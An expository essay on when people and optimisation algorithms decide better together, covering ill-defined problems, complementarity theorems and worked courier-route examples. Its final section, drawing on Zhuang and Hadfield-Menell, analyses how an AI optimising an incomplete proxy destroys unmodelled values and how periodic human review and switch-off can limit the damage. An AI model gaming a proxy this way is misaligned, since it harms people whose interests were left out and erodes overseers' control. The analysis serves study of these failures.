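# When people and optimisation algorithms decide better together on ill-defined problems

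## Ill-defined problems, optimisers and what counts as doing better together

Many organisations divide a decision between a person and an optimiser, which is any algorithm or AI system that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints. Airlines use optimisers to assign crews, hospitals use them to draw up nurses' rosters, and school districts use them to plan bus routes. The person can usually change parts of the result. For example, a dispatcher can reorder the stops, and a head nurse can swap two shifts. Researchers in psychology and operations research (the study of planning by mathematical methods) have long asked whether this power improves decisions. Advances in AI have made the question more pressing, because the algorithms are often better than the people supervising them at the part of the task that somebody has written down, but that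 part may not be the whole task.

### A delivery round as an optimisation problem

Suppose a courier has ten parcels to deliver to ten addresses before returning to the depot. Each order in which the van could visit the addresses is an option, and there are 3,628,800 of them. The formal objective is the quantity that the optimiser has to minimise or maximise, which here might be total driving time. Constraints are conditions that an acceptable option must meet, such as reaching the pharmacy before noon and finishing by four, when the driver's shift ends. In symbols, the optimiser searches for the option x in X that minimises f(x), where f is the formal objective and X is the set of options that meet the constraints.

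Exact optimisers return an option in X that is guaranteed to score at least as well as any other. For ten stops, a computer can do this almost instantly. With hundreds of stops, several vans and many delivery windows, an exact method may take too long, so planners use heuristics, which find a good option quickly but cannot guarantee that it is the best.

The customer at number 14 works nights and would prefer that nobody rang the bell before noon, but neither f nor X reflects this. If the courier company would care about this once somebody mentioned it, its model has a missing constraint, meaning a condition or value that matters to the people concerned but is absent from the optimiser's model. The optimiser will then return the best round according to the model, which may not be the best round for the people concerned.

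### Problems whose terms emerge during the work

An ill-defined problem is a decision problem whose goals, constraints or options nobody has fully stated at the start. The psychologist Walter Reitman gave such problems their first extended treatment in the 1960s. One of his cases was a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer began with hardly any constraints except that the piece had to be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint because it leaves most of its content unspecified. The other constraints emerged as the composer broke the fugue down into exposition, development and conclusion, and the exposition into thematic material.

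Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up Reitman's idea under a slightly different name and asked what a problem would need in order to count as well structured. He thought a formal definition impossible and offered six marks instead:

- a definite test for any proposed solution, which a machine could apply
- a problem space that contains the starting state, the goal and everything in between
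- a representation of the possible moves, including moves that a solver might consider but could not legally make
- a way to represent any knowledge the solver may acquire about the problem
- an accurate model of what actions do in the outside world
- a practicable amount of computation for all of the above

Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting, but most of the goals remain open. The architect discovers further requirements while working. Thinking about the heating brings to mind the coldest likely outdoor temperature and the heat loss through the walls, and a scale model shows relations between parts of the building that the plans did not reveal. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well structured problem, although the design as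 a whole remains ill structured. With this method, a late decision can violate a requirement that an earlier one satisfied, and the architect may never think of some requirements that ought to apply.

Simon went further and argued that the world contains no well structured problems, "only ISPs [ill structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers". On this view, the delivery round looks well structured because an analyst has already decided what to count. Simon still expected machines to handle ill structured problems with familiar kinds of mechanisms, given a large memory of relevant knowledge and a way to bring up items from it at the right time. So the label "ill-defined" does not by itself show that a person has something to add. A machine with a good enough memory might retrieve the fact that some customers work nights, but it could use the fact that a particular customer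 does only if it had received that information.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, described a harder class of cases, which they named wicked problems. Their examples came from public policy, such as where to put a motorway or what to do about crime. The planner has no definitive statement of the problem and no rule for when to stop working on it. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and different groups judge them by different values. There is no final test of a plan, because its consequences keep spreading for years and nobody can build a motorway as an experiment and then undo it. Simon's architect lacks requirements that memory, reference books or the client can supply, whereas Rittel and Webber's planner may have all the requirements and still face people who disagree about which of them should count. Anyone who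 adds a constraint is then also taking a side in that disagreement.

### What a person can add

A person may contribute a fact, a value or constraint, or skill at searching. Studies often don't distinguish between these contributions, although each requires different evidence.

The standard example of a contributed fact comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. In the example, a formula predicts quite accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but today he broke his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to appear much in the data. Anyone who knows about the accident has private information, meaning a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, and should set the prediction aside. Meehl did not intend the case as a general defence of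 human judgement. In nearly all the comparisons he reviewed, the formulas did as well as the clinicians or better, and a clinician who treats every second patient as an exception will do worse than the formula.

The courier also knows that the night worker wants quiet, which the optimiser's model omits too. This wish affects which round is a good one, whereas the closed road affects how long a round takes. Perfect forecasts of driving times would therefore make the courier's knowledge of the closed road redundant, but they would not make the optimiser take the night worker's sleep into account.

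A person who is skilled at searching can improve a solution without adding new facts or goals. For example, a dispatcher looking at a heuristic's route on a map may notice that two legs cross and reverse the stops between them, making the route shorter by the optimiser's own measure.

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences between people and machine-learning models more finely, by stage of the decision: task definition, input, internal processing and output. Task definition includes values. A banker deciding on a loan may care about the bank's relationship with the client as well as the risk of default, and developers often find it impractical to encode all such concerns. Task definition also includes bad proxies, such as hospital software that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, which contributed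 to worse care for Black patients. Input includes private information, such as what a doctor learns from seeing the patient. Internal processing includes search, in which people rely on quick rules of thumb that can do better than complex models when uncertainty is high. Under output, the paper adds that a person may have more actions available, which the division into facts, values and search leaves out. A model that screens reports of child maltreatment can only recommend for or against an investigation, while a human screener can also telephone someone to find out more.

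The taxonomy covers decisions that rest only on predicting some outcome, so applying it to routes and timetables is an extension. It also lists possible differences, which may not matter in a given case. Reviewing earlier theory, *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) endorses the sensible rule that nobody should expect a benefit merely because a person and a model are working together. Researchers should identify the concrete source of the benefit, such as different information or objectives.

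People can contribute at several points. In an override, a person changes the algorithm's final output. In an input adjustment, the person changes what the algorithm receives, and the algorithm then decides. In interactive optimisation, the person sees solutions and changes the model or the search, the optimiser solves again, and the cycle repeats. This fits Simon's account of design well, because seeing a proposed solution can remind a person of a requirement they had not been considering. Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or showing options.

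### Complementarity and augmentation

Let L stand for average loss, the average size of the error over a set of cases. A person and an algorithm achieve complementarity when

L(combination) < min(L(human), L(AI)),

that is, when the combination does better than the person alone and better than the algorithm alone. Augmentation asks for less: the combination has to beat the person alone, whether or not it beats the algorithm. A driver who plans a 260-minute round unaided, and a 215-minute round with the help of software whose own answer takes 212 minutes, has gained from the software. The company would have gained slightly more by using the software's answer as it stood.

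Whether a whole literature shows that people and algorithms do better together can depend on the standard of comparison. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations beat unaided people on average but did worse than the better of the two working alone.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of where complementarity can come from. An AI and a person each classify the same 25 cases. Alone, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. A team that always chose the right answer when either partner had it would make only those 5 errors. The team in the example makes 9. It corrects 3 of the AI's errors by using the person's answers and gets 3 cases right that both partners got wrong alone, but it also gets 2 cases wrong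 that the AI alone got right. The team therefore makes 4 fewer errors than the AI, which is the better partner. The largest possible gain is 13, the number of errors the AI makes alone.

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in information and in the capability to process it. Differences in values are not included because every case in their set-up has a correct answer, so when two parties disagree, at least one is mistaken. When a person objects to an optimised plan because it is unfair or disruptive, there may be no such correct answer.

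Whether a team achieves complementarity also depends on the algorithm's current ability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that complementarity cannot occur at any level of AI capability unless the improving system becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of capability in which complementarity can occur shrinks as the overlap between person and AI grows. A related quantity is error correlation, the degree to which the person and the algorithm tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. If their errors are identical, neither can correct the other.

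Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to using complementarity as a gold standard. It is a yes-or-no property, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. It can be established only once the right answers are known, so it doesn't directly help someone decide now whether to follow the algorithm. It is also relative, so two very poor decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together. An average over all cases can hide a subgroup for whom the combination does worse, and the definition leaves out the time and effort that collaboration takes.

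Their remedy is to treat a record of past complementarity as only one piece of evidence that a particular way of working together is reliable, alongside evidence about the validity of the task, the training of the people and the monitoring of the system. To account for cost, they define a net gain, Δ − λc, where Δ is the better partner's loss minus the team's loss, c is the cost of the interaction, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. If the team spent 50 extra minutes on the 25 cases above, it avoided 0.08 errors per extra minute, so the collaboration was worthwhile only if the institution sets λ below 0.08. Ferrario and colleagues also provide a checklist of what developers should report.

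The proposal fixes the problems of size and cost fairly well. It cannot supply right answers where none exist, and λ is a value judgement, which is why the proposal calls for institutions to publish and justify the figure they choose. For ill-defined problems, its most useful recommendation may be that evaluators ask whether the task aims at the right thing or at a poorly motivated proxy for it.

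### The yardstick problem

Suppose an exact optimiser has found the best round, x*, and an evaluator scores it by the formal objective. By definition, f(x*) is no greater than f(x) for any other permitted x, so a courier who replaces x* with another permitted round makes the score worse or leaves it the same. Adding a constraint has the same effect, because the best option in a smaller set cannot beat the best option in the larger set that contains it. If the best round takes 212 minutes, and the best round that leaves number 14 until the afternoon takes 219, the courier's change makes the score seven minutes worse. Supplying a missing constraint, the contribution that matters most on an ill-defined problem, therefore cannot improve the score.

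A person can lower the score by removing a constraint, for instance by finding out that the pharmacy accepts parcels until two. The lower score then comes from changing the problem, not from finding a better answer to the original one.

The definition of complementarity gives the same result. If loss is the distance from the best achievable score, f(x) − f(x*), an exact optimiser has a loss of zero and leaves no room for improvement. Ferrario and colleagues mention the equivalent case in prediction, a perfect AI, and treat it as degenerate. That is mostly right for prediction, because the correct answers come from the world and few systems match them all. Zero loss is common in optimisation, though, because the model itself determines the correct answer.

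Human help can therefore show in two circumstances. First, if the optimiser's search is inexact, a person may find a better option by the optimiser's own measure. Second, the result may be judged by a different measure, such as minutes on real roads instead of modelled ones, customers' satisfaction, or a fuller objective that an experimenter has fixed but withheld from the algorithm. In Boston, for example, people applied a different measure from the optimiser's when the city dropped an optimised school timetable after families objected.

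A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues illustrates how much this choice matters. They trained a simulated human and a simulated machine on the same kind of data but let the human weigh errors differently, in line with psychological findings that people give too much weight to small probabilities. They judged the combination by a mixture of the two objectives. When the two objectives were identical, there was no complementarity. When they differed, the best combination beat both partners, mostly by assigning each case to one of them rather than averaging their answers. The simulation used the best possible combining weights, so its result is an upper limit on what a real team could do.

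Changing how success is measured also carries a risk. If the measure is the satisfaction of the person who changed the plan, the change will nearly always look good, and a planner can defend any override afterwards by naming some value that the model left out. The evidence is stronger when the evaluator has fixed the fuller measure in advance and applied it to the person alone, the optimiser alone and the combination. The result also depends on which version of the optimiser is used as "the algorithm alone". Once the courier's constraint is in the model, the updated optimiser will respect it without help. The figures may then no longer show complementarity, even though the courier's contribution is still improving every delivery round.

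Different kinds of study measure performance differently. Experiments on prediction usually count errors against known answers, while experiments on search may measure the length of a route, which is the formal objective itself. Studies of planning tools often ask users whether they are satisfied with the result, and field studies can measure sales, costs or delays. Findings about how much people add therefore depend on the measure used.

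## Theory when the goal is agreed: how errors must differ for a combination to win

Most theoretical work avoids the yardstick problem by assuming that every case has a right answer and that everybody scores mistakes the same way. Theorists then ask how a person's mistakes must differ from an algorithm's for a combination to beat both. Some parts of planning fit these assumptions well. For example, anyone can compare a forecast of how long a delivery round will take with the time it took.

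### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the routing software and the courier each estimate the length of a round in minutes. Let σ_A and σ_H be the standard deviations of the software's errors and the courier's, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that each partner's errors average zero. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011), which treats the same problem for two forecasting models, points out that a modeller can always correct a bias first.

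A weighted average gives the courier weight w and the software weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The variance of its error, which here equals its mean squared error, is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H.

Let the software be the better forecaster, so that σ_A is smaller than σ_H. At w = 0 the variance is the software's own, σ_A². Moving a little weight to the courier changes it at the rate 2σ_A(ρσ_H − σ_A), which is negative only when

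ρ < σ_A / σ_H.

V(w) is a parabola that opens upwards, so if it does not fall at the start it never falls below its starting value. The combination can therefore beat the better partner only if the error correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. When this holds, the best weight on the courier is

w* = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H).

With σ_A = 1 and σ_H = 2, the software's variance is 1, the courier's is 4 and the threshold is 0.5:

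| Error correlation | Best weight on the courier | Variance at that weight | Weight at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A courier whose errors are typically twice as large can thus remove a fifth of the software's squared error, provided the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. This gain depends heavily on the weights, since a half-and-half average has 1.25 times the error variance of the software alone.

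If the correlation rises to 0.75, the formula gives a weight of −0.25. The best forecast would move away from the courier's estimate, going below the software's figure whenever the courier's was above it. A statistician with good records might do this, but few teams would, and the restriction to weights between 0 and 1 rules it out. The threshold also falls as the software improves. If σ_A drops to 0.5 while the courier stays the same, the correlation must be below 0.25 for a combination to help, and even unrelated errors reduce the mean squared error by only about 6 per cent.

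*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the method to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 proposed choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. With those weights, the combination is never worse than the best single forecast, since it can put all the weight on that forecast. This guarantee assumes that the standard deviations of the errors and their correlation are known. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on error correlation for human-AI teams and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on forecasting benchmarks.

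A team cannot average a yes and a no, so it needs a rule for disagreements. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) considers a team that accepts any shared answer and tosses a coin when the partners disagree. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 70 per cent, the team is right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the correlation between their errors. To do better, the team needs some sign of which partner is more likely to be right when they disagree, such as each partner's confidence. The paper shows that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on confidence can beat the better partner. Above that level, most disagreements occur where both partners are close to guessing.

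### Relying on each partner in the right cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and ask how much a team relies on each partner for each type. On type i, the algorithm has average loss a_i and the unaided person h_i. The team's loss on that type is (1 − w_i)a_i + w_i h_i, where w_i is the weight on the person. The team's loss therefore always lies between a_i and h_i. Averaged over all cases, the algorithm's loss is A and the person's is H.

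They prove that complementarity is impossible in three situations. If neither partner's loss varies between types, the team's loss lies between A and H on every type, so switching between partners cannot help. If one partner is at least as good on every type, giving the other any weight cannot reduce the loss. And if the team gives the person the same weight w on every case, its average loss is (1 − w)A + wH, which cannot be below the smaller of A and H.

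The result on fixed weights seems to contradict the courier example, where a fixed weight of 0.20 produced a gain, but the two differ in whether errors can cancel. If a round takes 200 minutes and the software estimates 190 and the courier 214, the plain average is 202, which is closer than either estimate. Donahue and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the team never does better than its better partner on any type of case. They justify the assumption by describing a team that interpolates between two predictions, but interpolation lets opposite errors cancel. The lemma therefore fits teams that pick one partner's answer better than it fits teams that average numbers.

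Their main example is a doctor who uses an algorithm to grade the severity of a disease. Two types of patient are equally common, and loss is the average error in grades. Only the spread of the losses differs between the two versions below:

| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Narrow spread, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
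| Narrow spread, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Wide spread, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Wide spread, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Wide spread, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor relies on the algorithm equally well in both versions, but only the wide spread leads to complementarity. When the algorithm is the better partner on average, the general condition is

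(H − A) × (average weight on the person) < Cov(w_i, a_i − h_i).

The left side is the loss added by relying on the weaker partner at all, and the covariance on the right measures how far the team shifts weight to the person on cases where the algorithm does relatively poorly. In the example, the added loss is 0.125 for both spreads, while the covariance is 0.100 for the narrow spread and 0.175 for the wide one. The team can win even when both partners find the same cases hard. If the doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, both do worse on type 1, but the team's average loss is still 0.45.

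In this model, complementarity always makes results worse for some type of case than with the person alone. The team could do better than the doctor on every type only if the algorithm also did, and then complementarity would be impossible. With the wide spread, the loss on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. A hospital might reasonably refuse that trade-off, especially if type 2 patients belonged mostly to one social group.

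### Why confidence is not enough

A team could try to find each partner's strengths by comparing how confident they are. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show that this isn't guaranteed to work, even when the partners judge their own reliability perfectly. They assume that outcomes are yes-or-no, that accuracy is the only measure, and that the partners are calibrated, so when a partner gives a probability of 0.9, the answer is yes nine times in ten. They also assume that a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, and that nobody has records of how the partners' predictions and the outcomes are related.

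Under these assumptions, any rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate partner must essentially always follow the same partner. The proof contains a recipe for building cases in which other rules fail. Here is a small instance, in which the software and the courier predict whether customers are at home:

| Addresses | Customer | Software's probability of "at home" | Courier's probability |
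|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | at home | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | at home | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | out | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The software and the courier are both calibrated. The software gives a 0.9 probability that the customer is at home at each of 30 addresses, and 27 are. The courier gives 0.4 at five of these, and two are at home. A team that follows whoever is more confident makes errors at the three addresses where the customer is out. The software alone makes the same three errors, and the courier alone makes two. On a second street with the roles reversed, the team again makes three errors, the courier three and the software two. Over both streets the team makes six errors, while either partner alone would have made five.

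The software's 0.9 is reliable across all the addresses where it gives that figure, but badly wrong at those where the courier gives 0.4. Only a completely certain prediction avoids this problem, because no further information can overturn it. The theorem therefore allows one kind of division of labour, in which one partner decides every case except those where the other is certain that the decision is wrong. Meehl's broken-leg example comes close to this arrangement.

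Peng and colleagues describe two ways around their theorem. If the partners err independently, majority votes and averages can work, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Nobody can ensure independence between a person and an algorithm, so the more practical way is to collect data on how their predictions and the outcomes vary together, and learn from it whom to trust when. The choice of loss also matters, because under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse partner. Peng and colleagues' theorem is about guarantees, so a particular team may still beat both its members.

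### Information and its misuse

A person can have good advice and use it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the two with an exact identity:

loss of person alone − loss of person with AI = v(A | H) − misuse penalty.

The term v(A | H) is the improvement an ideal user would get from the AI's signal on top of what the person already knows. The penalty is the average distance between the ideal user's decision and the one the person makes with the same information. With squared error, the identity holds because the ideal decision is the expected value given all the information. Its remaining error is uncorrelated with that information, so any departure from the ideal decision adds its own squared size to the average loss. The identity also holds for a family of other losses, including cross-entropy, a common measure for probability forecasts. The paper calls this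 the complementarity gap, but it measures augmentation, because it compares the assisted person with the unassisted one.

The AI's information can be more useful to a person than its accuracy alone suggests. In one example, a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either, taken alone, raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is independent, flags from both raise it to 83.1 per cent.

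The main misuse of AI advice in the paper is correlation neglect, in which a person treats the advice as independent confirmation although both draw on some of the same evidence. Suppose that the person already knows two thirds of the AI's evidence, and that the person's own evidence is as precise as the general expectation they started with (precision is one divided by the variance). An AI with half the person's precision could cut the person's loss by just under 3.5 per cent, but counting the shared evidence twice adds back just under 4.8 per cent, so the person does 1.3 per cent worse with the AI than without it. If the AI is as precise as the person, it could cut the loss by 9.1 per cent and double counting adds back 5.4 per cent, so the team does better than either partner alone. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.1 times the person's, the AI alone does better than the team.

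If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps a person who makes this mistake. An ideal user would always do at least as well with the advice as without it, and at least as well as the AI alone. The prediction that a strong enough AI should decide alone therefore depends on people continuing to misuse its advice in the same way.

### The direction and size of a correction

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* gives the averaging result a geometric form. List the AI's errors on all cases as a vector r, and the differences between the person's estimates and the AI's as a vector d. Let θ be the angle between them. Some average of the two beats both partners when

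cos θ < 0 and |d| / |r| > −cos θ.

For an average to beat both predictions, the person's disagreement with the AI must point at least partly against the AI's error, and it must go far enough. Suppose two legs of a route take 20 and 30 minutes, and the AI predicts 24 and 33. Its errors are 4 and 3, so its total squared error is 25. A courier who predicts 18 and 31 has a squared error of 5. The best average gives the courier a weight of 0.75 and has a squared error of 2.5. If the courier instead predicts 23 and 32, the disagreement is in the right direction but too small. Giving the AI any weight makes the estimate worse, so the team should use the courier's figures alone. If the courier predicts 28 and 36, the disagreement adds to the AI's error, and the team should ignore it.

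For unbiased errors, these requirements are equivalent to the earlier correlation condition. The direction requirement, cos θ < 0, means ρ < σ_A/σ_H, and the size requirement means ρ < σ_H/σ_A. When the AI is the better partner, only the direction requirement can fail.

The paper also proposes a stricter benchmark than the usual one, under which the team must beat the better of the two partners' answers on each case. A team that only chooses between those answers can never do this. In Hemmer and colleagues' example of 25 cases, a team that always chose correctly would reduce the AI's 13 errors to 5 and still show no complementarity under this benchmark. The benchmark can show whether working together produced anything that neither partner had offered. It is less useful for deciding whether to adopt a team, because no organisation has the alternative of always picking the better answer.

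### Counting good and bad corrections

For yes-or-no decisions, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the conditions as counts. They assume at first that the team keeps any answer on which the person and the AI agree. Complementarity, which they call synergy, then requires two things:

- when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong (human correction)
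- when it follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong (algorithmic correction)

Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient. If the AI is the more accurate partner, human correction is enough, because algorithmic correction then follows from it. A more general version lets the team abandon an answer that both partners share. For each partner, the number of good corrections minus the number of bad ones must then exceed the number of times the team abandoned a correct shared answer minus the number of times it abandoned a wrong one.

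Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then made a final decision. Synergy appeared in three. In the knee-scan study, which showed no synergy, when the final decision matched the clinician's first diagnosis rather than the AI's advice, it was right 202 times and wrong 238 times. The AI alone was right in 80 per cent of cases and the assisted clinicians in 77 per cent. In a study of bowel lesions, the same kind of decision was right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Assisted clinicians were right in 80 per cent of cases there, compared with 77 per cent for clinicians alone and 73 per cent for the AI alone.

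In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and there was no human correction. The paper calls this a dominance trap and suggests that a strong AI discourages people from intervening, but seven separate studies cannot establish that cause. A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to correct, so the same pattern could appear even if people were just as willing to intervene. The conditions are almost a restatement of the result, since subtracting the AI's correct answers from the team's leaves exactly these counts. They show where a team gained or lost but do not predict whether a new team will gain.

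### Agreement, trust and useful disagreement

An AI that differs from people in useful ways may lose their trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who keeps their own answer when confident. When unsure, the person follows the AI with probability 1 − D, where D is the share of the person's confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them.

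Suppose the person is wrong on 40 per cent of the cases they are unsure about. One AI is wrong on only 10 per cent of those cases, but contradicts the person on 30 per cent of the cases they are confident about. The person follows it 70 per cent of the time, so the team's error on the unsure cases is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 per cent. Another AI is wrong on 15 per cent of the unsure cases, but contradicts the person on only 10 per cent of the confident ones. The person follows it 90 per cent of the time, so the team's error is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 17.5 per cent, lower than with the first AI even though the second is less accurate on the unsure cases.

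Amin and colleagues prove that a single model faces a worsening trade-off between agreeing with a person and being accurate on the cases where that person needs help. If the two goals still conflict as the model approaches full agreement, each further gain in agreement brings an ever larger loss of accuracy on those cases. They therefore train two models, one to agree with people where people are confident and one to be right where they are not, and switch between them. On an image benchmark built from data on people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9 per cent over a model trained for its own accuracy, and by 6 per cent over a single model trained for the team's. The drawback is that people trust the agreeable model because it repeats what they already believe, including their confident mistakes.

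### Cases without an agreed answer

All these results, like the definition of complementarity that Ferrario and colleagues use, apply only where there are right answers and a loss that everybody accepts. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that factors besides the loss, such as how people reach a decision, may sometimes matter more. Parts of an ill-defined problem meet these requirements. For example, a company can compare predictions of driving times, or of the chance that a customer is at home, with what later happens, and so measure whose errors differ and how.

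If the company scores rounds by driving time, a manager who counted corrections as Campagner and colleagues do would record the courier's afternoon delivery to the night worker at number 14 as a bad correction. Because the courier makes the same change every day, the seven extra minutes also look like a bias. If the manager followed the usual advice to correct a bias before averaging, the plan would again ignore the night worker's sleep.

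A team also cannot average two routes the way it averages two forecasts. The average of 190 and 214 minutes is 202 minutes, but there is usually no route halfway between two others. The courier and the software have to choose one of their routes, join parts of both, or search again with the afternoon delivery as a constraint.

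## Theory when the objective is incomplete: what a human constraint is worth

Adding the afternoon delivery as a constraint and searching again makes sense only if the night worker's sleep is worth seven minutes of driving. Some theorists study such questions by assuming the objective leaves something out and asking how much harm the omission does and how much of that harm a person can undo.

### Why optimisation uses up whatever the objective omits

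*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each one. A state of the world s is feasible when C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so the attributes compete for a shared resource such as time or money. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a machine, whose objective, called a proxy, includes only J of the L attributes. The machine raises the proxy step by step, as far as the shared resource allows.

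If this process settles at some state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor. If one were still above it, the machine could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise a named one. The proxy would go up, so the process would not have settled. This holds however the machine searches, and a better optimiser just reaches the floor sooner. In the same way, a route planner that minimises driving time will wake the night worker to save one second.

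Their example is a website that ranks content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so utility starts at 16. If the machine optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are 5. The machine then continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, less than at the start, although someone who checked the results early would have concluded that the proxy worked.

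The main theorem gives the conditions under which this kind of decline is certain. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy ends below that level if two conditions hold:

- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable
- at least one unnamed attribute has a sufficiently low floor

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. It fails if utility is x + 0.1y and the attributes trade one for one, because moving a unit from y to x then always raises utility. The second condition limits how far the theorem applies to everyday planning. A courier can wake the night worker only once a day, so the damage has a limit, although it may still be much larger than the driving time saved.

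An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward, a twentieth of the reward for the real goal, for something useful only as a means. Reaching the goal forces the machine to wait a long time before it can receive any more reward, whereas staying where it is gives it the small reward at every step. If the reward for the goal is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step and staying put yields 5. The best policy under the proxy therefore never pursues the goal.

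### A rough constraint in numbers

The following illustration shows how much a rough human rule can be worth. Someone has to divide ten units of effort between x, which the organisation measures, and y, which it does not. The optimiser maximises x. A person who does not know the ideal split adds the rule that y must be at least 3. The table gives the true value of the result when y matters as much as x, and when it matters a tenth as much:

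| | Value if it is √x + √y | Value if it is √x + 0.1√y |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone (x = 10, y = 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| With the rule (x = 7, y = 3) | 4.38 | 2.82 |
| Best possible split | 4.47 | 3.18 |

When both matter equally, the rule recovers about 93 per cent of the value that the incomplete objective lost, even though the person's figure is 40 per cent below the best split of five and five. Any minimum for y between 0 and 10 would be better than none. Minimums of 1 and 9 both give a value of 4.

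When y matters a tenth as much, the same rule does harm. The optimiser's answer was already within 0.02 of the best, and the rule costs 0.34. If the true value is √x + k√y, with k no greater than 1, a minimum of m improves on the optimiser only when

m < 40k² / (1 + k²)².

With k = 0.1, the minimum would have to be below 0.39 to help. A minimum of 3 helps only if k is above about 0.30. The person can therefore be quite wrong about the right amount of y, but has to be roughly right about how much y matters.

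The optimiser's own score cannot show which case applies, because measured by x the rule costs three units out of ten in both columns.

### Correcting the objective repeatedly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the machine to change any attribute left out of the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. This is hard to build because the designer has to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is interactive optimisation, in which a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off.

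Interaction alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the machine destroys a large amount of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before the person can react, so the only safe course is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up unnamed attributes only to the extent that the named ones benefit. The person then has a workable strategy, which is to name the J attributes with the highest sensitivity,

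(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

or the extra utility from a little more of attribute i per unit of the shared resource. Close to the current state, any gain in this proxy raises utility. As the state changes so do the sensitivities, and the person updates the list.

In the ten-unit illustration with equal weights, suppose the work starts at x = 2 and y = 8, with a value of 4.24. The value is more sensitive to the scarcer attribute, so the person names x. If the machine moves one unit between reviews, the person can stop it at x = 5 and y = 5, where the value is 4.47. If it moves six units, then at the first review x = 8 and y = 2, and the value is 4.24 again. If it moves eight, the value has fallen to 3.16. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how far the machine changes the world between reviews. Route planning meets this requirement easily because a dispatcher can inspect a proposed round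 before anyone drives it, but a ranking system that updates itself every hour may not.

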